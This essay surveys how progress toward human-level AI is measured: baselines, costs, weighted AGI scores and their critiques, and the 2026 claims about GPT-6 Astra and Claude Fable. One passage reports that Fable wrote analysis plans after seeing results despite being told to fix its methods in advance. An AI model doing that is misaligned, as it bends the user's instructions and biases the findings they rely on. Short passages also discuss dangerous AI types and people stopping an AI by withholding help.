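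People are furthest ahead in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. They assumed a human score of 100 per cent, rather than measuring it, because people routinely do these tasks. A more careful baseline would be lower, since people sometimes fail too, but it would hardly change the result. Moravec's observation that machines are good at reasoning and poor at perception and movement still describes them fairly well.

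### Whether AI has a general factor

If AI's abilities rose and fell together, as people's tend to, a forecaster could follow one score instead of a separate score for each ability. There are signs that they do. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, and OpenAI also reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Newer models also do better than older ones on most tests.

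An analyst who collected the scores of many models on many tests would therefore expect strong correlations. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities, would probably show one large common factor. Psychologists found g in people's test results in much the same way.

But AI abilities could share a common factor and still be balanced differently from human abilities. Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 20, 35 and 50 in reading diagrams. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 40 points higher in mathematics than in reading diagrams. If the median person scores 50 on both tests, the first model is ahead in mathematics, but only the third matches the median person in reading diagrams. Correlation does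 not measure this gap because it depends only on how each score varies around its own average.

The factor could also arise because a collection of AI models includes systems built years apart with very different amounts of training compute, whereas psychologists usually compare people of similar age. Similarly, in a study of children aged 6 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all correlate because all three increase with age. Testing whether AI has something like g would require comparing models of about the same date and training compute. Correlations among those models could be much weaker.

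In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compared six AI systems on 18 abilities, including kinds of memory, self-control, spatial understanding and social skill. They used a language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability a test question requires, and then estimated the level at which each system began to fail. They compare this to finding how high an athlete can jump, which is more useful than knowing what share of her jumps succeeded.

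Scores varied more between abilities than between model families. This would be expected if models from different companies share the same strengths and weaknesses, which would produce both a strong common factor and a very uneven profile. However, six systems are a small sample, and the scale is only loosely tied to human performance. The researchers designed level 1 to be achievable by most adults and level 5 by only a small minority, but they based these levels on their own judgement rather than on human test results.

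Employers can also infer less from an AI's high test score than from a person's. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), bar exams predict who will be a competent lawyer because the knowledge a person needs to pass carries over to legal practice. The same mark from a model would not be good evidence that it could do the rest of the job. Prunty and colleagues add that employers never test adults for basic skills, such as finding their way around a cluttered room, because they can take them for granted. An AI system might lack any of these skills. Models may also have seen published psychological tests, or close copies of them, during training.

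### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

AI can be ahead of one group of people and behind another on the same test. Harsha Nori and colleagues tested a system of several AI models on 304 difficult medical cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists, the journal had published the cases because they were unusual, and the doctors could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. In practice, a family doctor would refer such a patient to a specialist. The result is good evidence that AI can diagnose rare diseases better than a generalist working alone, but not that it can do so better than a hospital.

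The older ARC tests raise the same problem with ordinary people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together they solved every puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on a version of the same test, about the same as either person alone and slightly worse than the two together.

The difference is much larger on ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final test, so people as a group score 100 per cent, but only 62 per cent of 13,405 individual attempts succeeded. Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, which is below the group score and well above the individual success rate. The comparison is rough, because with so many attempts, some must have been on puzzles outside the evaluation sets. Still, a forecaster who used the individual success rate as the human baseline would have recorded an earlier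 date for AI surpassing people than one who used the group score.

Whether AI or people score higher on a task can depend on how much time they are given. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The agents worked faster at the start, while people made better use of extra time. These agents are now out of date, but the time limit will affect any comparison with this pattern.

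#### Cost

AI can score higher than people on a test but still be behind them when cost is taken into account. The table shows ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at three levels of reasoning effort, and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
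| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that has worked out the rules wastes fewer moves. This part of the test has 55 games (*Schema*, 2026), so the best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it. Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a person who completed the game. If the price of a given result fell tenfold every year, AI would match the human cost about 15 months after matching the human score, or more than four years after if the price only halved each year.

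Because most of a player's fee pays for her time and willingness, ARC Prize also suggests comparing Astra's price with the cost of the energy her brain uses. The same amount of energy bought as electricity costs about 0.067 cents per game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. This is unfair to the AI because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and possibly profit, while the brain figure covers only energy. To compare energy use properly, ARC Prize would need to know how much electricity Astra used.

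The cost of competing on such tests may fall quickly. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an open-source program that can run offline, according to Faisal. The competition used a different set of games, so the score is not directly comparable with Astra's.

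## Combining abilities into one score, 2025 to 2026

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and 31 other researchers proposed combining AI's uneven abilities into an "AGI score" from 0 to 100 per cent. They based the score on their definition of AGI as AI with at least the range and depth of mental ability of a well-educated adult.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

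The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, the method behind the general factor g. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

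Hendrycks and his colleagues drew ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10 per cent of the score to reward breadth. They left out movement and touch, which they saw as depending on a system's limbs and sensors rather than its mind. The skills within each domain have weights too. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding a general rule from examples, 2 each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and 1 each for planning and for working out a sorting rule from feedback alone.

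The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions but has no fixed exam. To check long-term memory storage, a tester might ask a system about a film she showed it the previous weekend. To check for hallucinations (confident false statements), she might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. Anyone can set such tasks and judge the answers. Because testers write their own questions, it is harder for developers to train their systems on them, but two testers may give the same system different scores.

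| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27 | 57 |

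A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Neither model could store new information long term, and both scored zero for avoiding hallucinations.

Developers work around such weaknesses with what the paper calls "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and his colleagues thought rereading would fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. This now looks doubtful for software, since models reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. However, they work much faster than a person, so they may have less to remember.

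No model later than GPT-5 seems to have an official score. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's results to represent leading AI. A model such as GPT-6 Astra would probably score well above 57, given how much AI has improved at visual puzzles and unfamiliar games, but nobody can say how far above without running the tests.

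### The case against equal weights

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that weighting abilities equally is itself a claim that they all matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He would give more weight to abilities central to intelligence.

Between 60 and 90 per cent of each of his weights comes from how strongly the ability correlates with g in people, and the rest from a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and literacy 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, memory storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6.

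Reynolds objected that equal weights give too high a score to a system with no lasting memory and full marks in everything else, but his own weights raise that score from 90 to 93 per cent. They also raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30.

Correlations among people can mislead about what a machine needs, because they depend on differences, and people differ little in the abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost every healthy adult can remember a conversation from yesterday, so a test of this would hardly correlate with g, even though a person who could not do it would struggle to hold a job. Weights based on human data can therefore be small for a basic ability that machines lack. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations are only a substitute for the evidence he wants. He suggests that developers weaken one ability of an AI system at a time and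 measure how much the others decline, an experiment nobody could ethically do on people.

How abilities are divided into domains also affects their weights. CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but the AGI score counts them as two domains, which gives them 20 per cent of the total. If they were combined into one of nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would score 61.

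Reynolds also objects that the score records performance at a single moment. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning and then, a day later and without its earlier notes, scores 30 per cent on similar problems, the first result measured something temporary. He proposes also measuring whether a system's pattern of strengths survives a change in testing conditions, whether the system retains what a tester has taught it, and whether it corrects its own errors. The first of these measures relies on the correlation between the old and new scores, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect result. A tester would have to report the scores as well.

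### When strengths offset weaknesses

Any weighted average allows compensation, whatever the weights. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage. He replaces the average with a family of formulas called generalised means:

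score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores in n domains and p controls how much compensation the formula allows. Take a system with scores of 90 and 10.

- With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 50.
- As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is 30 (the square root of 90 × 10).
- With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is 18.
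- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

To avoid choosing a single value of p, Fourati averaged score(p) over all values from −1 to 1. He applied this to the published domain scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
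| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

His average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total, but this hardly affects the comparison. GPT-5 is more than halfway to human level by the ordinary average but less than a quarter of the way by his combined score. He also compared newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 17 other benchmarks and found that models with similar averages could have quite different combined scores.

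The combined score is very sensitive to results near zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean exactly 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. His figure of 16 per cent depends on the number chosen. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent in memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 39 per cent and its combined score about 36, although its average would have risen by only a tenth of a point. The published scores are in whole points, each worth 10 per cent of a domain, so testers could not have detected this difference.

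Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the skills within each domain, GPT-5's score for hearing fell from 60 per cent to almost zero, because the model understands speech well but failed at rhythm, musical judgement and telling similar speech sounds apart. A tester who splits a domain into enough small skills will probably find one at which the system fails completely, and many people would also fail completely at one of them.

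Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since reached 90 per cent, but this does not show that AI is 90 per cent of the way to general intelligence.

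Hendrycks and his colleagues had already conceded much of the criticism, writing that other weights could be reasonable and that a simple sum could be misleading. For example, a system that scores 90 per cent overall but 0 in memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compared intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison supports a rule like Fourati's. They also recommended that testers publish the ten separate scores alongside the total.

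### The same abilities with different crossing dates

The rule for combining abilities affects the date at which AI surpasses humans. Suppose an AI scores 150, 90 and 20 on three abilities, where 100 is the human baseline, and each score rises 10 points a year. With equal weights, its average is 86.7 and reaches 100 in 1.3 years. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its average is already 119.

If ability above the human baseline doesn't count, each score stops at 100. The first ability has already reached this cap, the second will reach it in one year and the third in eight. No average of the three scores can reach 100 until the third does, in eight years.

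| Rule | Years to reach 100, no cap | Score today, capped | Score in four years, capped | Years to reach 100, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.3 | 70 | 87 | 8 |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0 | 89 | 96 | 8 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 3.3 | 57 | 80 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 2.8 | 56 | 84 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 8 | 20 | 60 | 8 |

With the cap, the date is eight years away under any weights, as long as each ability has some weight. The weights change only how close the system seems before then. The same system can score 89 or 57 depending on the weights, so a reader may think human-level AI is almost here or far off.

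Weights matter again if a forecaster lowers the threshold slightly, to a capped score of 95. The system then reaches the threshold in 3 years with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in 6.5 years with equal weights, and in 7 years with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The times differ because a threshold of 95 allows a larger weakness in an ability with a low weight than in one with a high weight.

Extrapolating the total AGI score is risky because no domain can earn more than 10 points. The score rose by 30 points between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through these two results reaches 100 in early 2029. The same calculation gives early 2028 with Reynolds's weights and 2036 with Fourati's combined score. At least two of these dates must be wrong, because all three scores reach 100 per cent on the same day, when the last domain does. The last domain could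 well be memory storage. Both models scored 0 there, so the published results show no trend that could be used to predict when it will reach 100 per cent.

A cap also hides how far a system exceeds human ability. A system that is slightly better than people at mathematics and one that solves problems no mathematician can solve both get 10 points. A cap is appropriate for judging whether a machine has every human ability, but not for judging what it could do to the economy or to an enemy's computers.

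### Weights for economic value

Weights based on human psychology are suited to comparing minds. A finance ministry may be more interested in how much valuable work AI can do, and could weight each ability by what employers pay for it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model similarly weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020.

Hendrycks and his colleagues kept economic value out of the AGI score. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks's team notes that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The team uses the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

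Prices also change as AI improves. Companies once paid many people to do calculations by hand, so weights based on wages at the time would have made arithmetic look like a major part of human ability. Today's wages would give it almost no weight. If AI makes an ability cheap, updated weights will shift towards the abilities that remain expensive, which are usually the ones AI still lacks. A score that uses current prices could therefore rise slowly even while AI takes over a lot of work.

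The economists' weak-link argument supports letting strong abilities compensate less for weak ones. Suppose a lawyer spends half her time drafting contracts and half meeting clients. If an AI drafts contracts 100 times as fast as she does but meets clients no faster, it does the whole job only about twice as fast, because the meetings still take as long as before. The harmonic mean of 100 and 1 gives the correct speedup, 1.98, while the ordinary average gives 50.5. This justifies using p = −1, the harmonic mean, in Fourati's formula when a job consists of consecutive steps. Economists use the same family of formulas to describe production, and choose p according to how easily one input can replace another.

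A weak ability limits an AI only if the AI has to do that part of the job itself. If a person takes over wherever the AI is below the human baseline, the three abilities in the earlier example become 150, 100 and 100. Together, the person and the AI already do better than the person alone, although the AI will not match the person in every ability for another eight years. An economy could therefore gain a great deal from AI long before AI could replace most workers.

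### Weights for danger

Someone concerned about danger needs a different rule. *A Definition of AGI* lists types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could create a new infectious disease, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks.

An average is unsuitable for this purpose because an AI needs only one way to cause a disaster. A better rule would list the possible ways, score each by the AI's weakest ability among those required, and use the highest score as the measure of danger. Strength in one required ability would then not make up for weakness in another. In the earlier example, suppose one kind of attack requires only the first two abilities and another requires all three. The AI will match people in everything needed for the first attack in one year, and in everything needed for the second in eight years.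 A security agency should plan for the earlier date, even if other attacks are still impossible then.

Establishing the list of attacks is harder than doing the arithmetic, because an AI may find a method that requires none of the abilities people would have relied on, and human helpers could supply the abilities it lacks.

### Whether a human test suits a machine

All these rules assume that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is concluding that a machine works like the human mind because it achieves human-level results.

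Da Pelo and colleagues' main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices so well that its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on one of the tasks, giving them a description of how it worked but no special training. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, which suggests that good predictions alone are little evidence of a human-like mind.

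The objection matters less if the AGI score only records what a system can do, since a machine that passes a memory test by searching a file has still passed it. It matters more when someone uses the score to predict performance on other tasks, as employers do with bar exams. A machine that can retell a story an hour after hearing it might still forget a manager's request if nobody has told it to save the request.

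*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why more test results may not settle such questions. Suppose a model answers many legal questions correctly, and each question includes the relevant text. We would expect these results from a model with general legal reasoning, but also from one that can only answer questions about text it is given. No number of further questions of the same type would distinguish between the two explanations. A lawyer who asked the model to find the current law would quickly discover which was right. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools made them free of hallucinations, but researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of the answers they checked.

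The stated aim of *A Definition of AGI* is to find out whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, rather than workarounds, but testers judge only the system's answers. They could partly address this mismatch by rewording questions, removing the system's search tools or repeating a test a week later. A large drop in the score would show that the original result depended on the conditions of the test.

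### Reporting the profile instead

Other researchers avoid a total, partly because systems with the same total can have very different abilities. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each combine several mental abilities, models with similar overall scores had visibly different strengths across seven categories. A total can also change when the tests change, even if the models don't. The Decoder reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to four categories of tests, fell from 73 to 50 in a new version. The company that runs the index had replaced three of the older tests, on which models were running out of room to improve.

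Google DeepMind's 2023 scale of AGI levels gives a system a rank instead of a percentage. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scale places leading language models at the first level, "Emerging", and reserves "Competent", the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI, for systems more capable than any then available to the public. To qualify for a level, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, so someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Dividing mathematics into twenty tasks would give it twenty times the influence.

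In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers want the test tasks to be private so that no system can have been trained on them.

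Most adults would fail their standard of beating the median adult in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People's abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one in eleven.

The researchers also do not settle how to combine scores for the many skills within a single faculty, such as memory. They suggest that a statistical model of how hard each question is could give better results than a simple average. Because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, their profiles so far describe only imaginary systems, and forecasters cannot yet draw a trend from them.

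The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own indicators in 2025. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, vision, creativity and handling objects, with 5 equivalent to human ability. Each level has a written description, so officials without technical training can see what the next level would involve. But the scale is too coarse for extrapolation, because a system may improve for years without changing level. The levels also may not be evenly spaced.

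Ability scales such as ADeLe, a rating system for AI tests, rate the demands of each question, as Prunty and colleagues did. A system's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds about half the time. METR's time horizon is similar but uses hours of human work instead of demand. Because tasks and systems share the same scales, an employer can compare a system's levels with a job's demands. If a job requires level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in social understanding, a system at levels 5 and 1 falls short, because its extra reasoning doesn't make up for its weaker social understanding. A forecaster could then estimate when AI is likely to meet all the demands of each job, without deciding how much reasoning is worth in general.

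## Claims of human-level AI and forecasts of its date in 2026

During 2026, four academics and two technology executives announced that AI had reached human level or was about to. Forecasts made since 2023 give dates from 2027 to 2116. Much of this disagreement is about what the AI has to be able to do. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser separates how many kinds of task a system can attempt from how well it does them, two qualities that people now combine in the term AGI. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. Because of that breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with language models, but anyone who also requires human-level performance gets a later date.

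### Who says AI has reached human level

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most careful case in a comment in the journal *Nature* early in 2026. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they looked for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance in each. They sorted the evidence into three tiers rather than proposing a single test.

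- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that leading language models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers, the highest that people are expected to reach. In 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

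The comment compares AI with an individual human, and no individual knows everything or can do every job. It argues similarly that a model's false statements do not disqualify it, because people have false memories, and that a model does not need a working body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes objections to the comment and some of its replies. One reply, about slow learning, is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

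Each of these comparisons is a reason to excuse only one weakness. Hawking could barely move, but he could remember last week's conversations and learn new physics from a few papers. A language model may have several of these weaknesses at once, and no human example shows that a mind with all of them would still count as human-level.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous raised other problems. Daniel Story found it puzzling to define general intelligence by what humans can do but then call critics biased for including control of a body, which is also a human ability. Tim Maudlin argued that a gigantic table storing an answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers matters. His objection is less important for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because such a table would still perform the same tasks.

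*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. The difference affects the date given for human-level AI, because some definitions of AGI require much more than an individual can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A bright school-leaver has general intelligence but would fall far short of that definition.

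Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, applied a much lower standard when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He gave 100,000 such agents zero chance of building a company like Nvidia. Meeting his standard depends partly on luck, since one success in a million attempts would be enough.

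In August, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AI had reached AGI "for many tasks", according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*. On 6 September he wrote, without that qualification, that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that the same post called for 400,000 Nvidia processors to come online. Huang has an obvious financial interest in the claim, but so do other executives who have been more cautious. Xataka reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella thinks AGI is still far off and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks it is some years away.

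In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AI had reached AGI. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, he said he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall between the model before Astra and the one after it.

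Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman sees computer use as a possible start of the "AGI era". An AI that can read a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard can use almost any program that people use, without engineers having to connect it to each one. OSWorld 2.0 tests this ability, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on it. Judging whether Astra is better than people at using a computer would require a human score on the same tasks.

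The definition in OpenAI's charter is harder to satisfy. In October, coding agents working without help could finish fewer than half of OpenAI researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left one of its own tests of economic work out of the Astra release, which makes it harder to tell what the model shows about AGI.

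### Objections to the claims about Astra

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus thought Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming but still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI.

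Marcus referred to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general. A system that fails three tasks does not meet this standard, however well it does on the others.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. One is to write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, which very few people could do. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult, and such an adult would fail the ten-task test. Marcus was right that Huang had not supported his claim, but a system could fail Marcus's test and still be human-level by that paper's definition.

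Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's own test, with one of the two harnesses. ARC Prize nevertheless warned that a near-perfect score on the test is not proof of AGI. A system could learn small games efficiently without being able to run a clinic or teach a class.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the past 76 years. These tests have little in common, and the society found that researchers have no generally accepted test. It also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or test.

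- Alan Turing's imitation game asks whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation.
- The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.
- Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people get paid for.

The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Finding out whether Astra passes will require testing Astra itself, and Astra would need a robot body for the coffee test.

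The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, which Astra helped to formalise and check. A forecaster who combines the best results of every model may describe a system that nobody has built. This matters less to an employer, who can buy several systems and give each one the work it does best. A forecast therefore has to state whether a single system must have all the abilities.

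Ethan Mollick, a professor who teaches entrepreneurship, reached a more favourable verdict in November after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs as a whole. He judged that Fable "almost" met it and called the model "Jagged AGI".

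Mollick asked Fable to find an open question in his field and write a research paper about it. Fable studied what happened when governments changed the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no matching changes in business activity, which suggested that many of the extra companies did very little.

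Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also wrote some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, although Mollick had asked it to settle its methods in advance.

Fable's website about a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 had similar problems. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable could fix the problems in minutes once Mollick explained them, but it had not detected them itself. METR had found a similar weakness in evaluations designed by models.

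Mollick's trials are weaker evidence about how Fable compares with experts, because he gave no expert the same assignments. He also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, but he ended the trial before it had to find a customer. Fable had estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. Mollick found its plan as impressive as a good one from a team of business students, but the plan is little evidence of whether Fable could run a company for a year.

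### Whether to stop asking about AGI

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has since argued that people should stop waiting for an "AGI moment". Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he told a summit in India in February 2026 that if AI remains jagged, it will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. He thought AI with dangerous abilities might already exist. The safety report he launched there describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A criminal could use such an agent even if it were bad at everything else.

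Bengio is right that the date of AGI is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, but some important effects of AI depend on how broad its abilities are. An AI that lacks an essential skill still needs people to supply it, and those people may notice what the AI is doing and refuse to help. An employer must also keep staff for whatever the AI cannot do. Forecasts of when the last weaknesses will disappear are therefore useful for planning employment and for judging how long people can still stop an AI by withholding their help. Bengio's argument also assumes that AI will stay jagged, but several well-known weaknesses have disappeared within two years.

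Yann LeCun and his co-authors reject AGI for a different reason. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at the tasks that helped their ancestors survive, and people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, yet programmers can easily build a machine that beats him, so on this view he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

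The paper argues that a useful definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that the popular ones each fail at least one of these conditions. A definition that requires a machine to do every possible task well is not achievable, because a machine with limited resources cannot do this. A definition limited to human tasks is achievable, but calling it general is inconsistent. OpenAI's definition is hard to measure, because a tester would need an ever-growing collection of jobs.

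Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement, meaning AI that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialised systems to be the best way to reach this goal, since a system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that folds only proteins.

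Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

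Forecasters can ask when AI will match people at a stated list of tasks without settling whether people are general, as long as somebody cares about those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word, and reply that the wrong word leads researchers to imitate people when they could aim higher. They may be right about what researchers should build, but that is no reason to stop forecasting when AI will catch up with people.

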